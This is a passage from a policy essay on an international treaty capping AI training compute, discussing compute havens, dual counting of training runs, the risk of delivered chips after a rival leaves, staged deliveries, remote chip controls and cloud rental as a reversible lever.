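If a treaty gives some states higher limits or later dates, developers may move training to those states, which could become compute havens inside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's drafters worried that CFC factories would relocate to countries outside the treaty, and included trade limits partly to prevent this. Training can move more easily than a factory, because a developer can rent a data centre abroad without sending its staff. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need only about a seventh of the computing power in the first phase of the UAE's campus.

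Negotiators could count each run against both the country that hosts the chips and the developer's home country, and apply the stricter limit. The Montreal Protocol likewise limited both production and consumption. Under this rule, an American company could not escape its home limit by training in Abu Dhabi unless it moved its headquarters or worked through a local partner. The extra time would be worth less to the host, which may have wanted it to attract foreign developers.

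Chip access raises a different problem, because the leader cannot recover chips it has delivered. If the near rival left the treaty after a year, it would keep the chips and could use them for the training the cap had forbidden. The leader could stop future sales, and the delivered chips would become outdated within a few years, but that might be too late. A leader that foresees this will offer few or no chips.

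Delivering in small batches would limit the loss. The near rival could make each stage of its compliance depend on the next delivery, as developing countries tied their compliance to the Multilateral Fund. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would permit more uses with fewer inspections. Such controls might let a supplier disable chips remotely, but China would have good reason to distrust hardware that its rival could switch off.

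Renting out AI chips is easier to reverse than selling them, since a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours. Washington could therefore begin by offering to relax its November 2026 rule on remote access.
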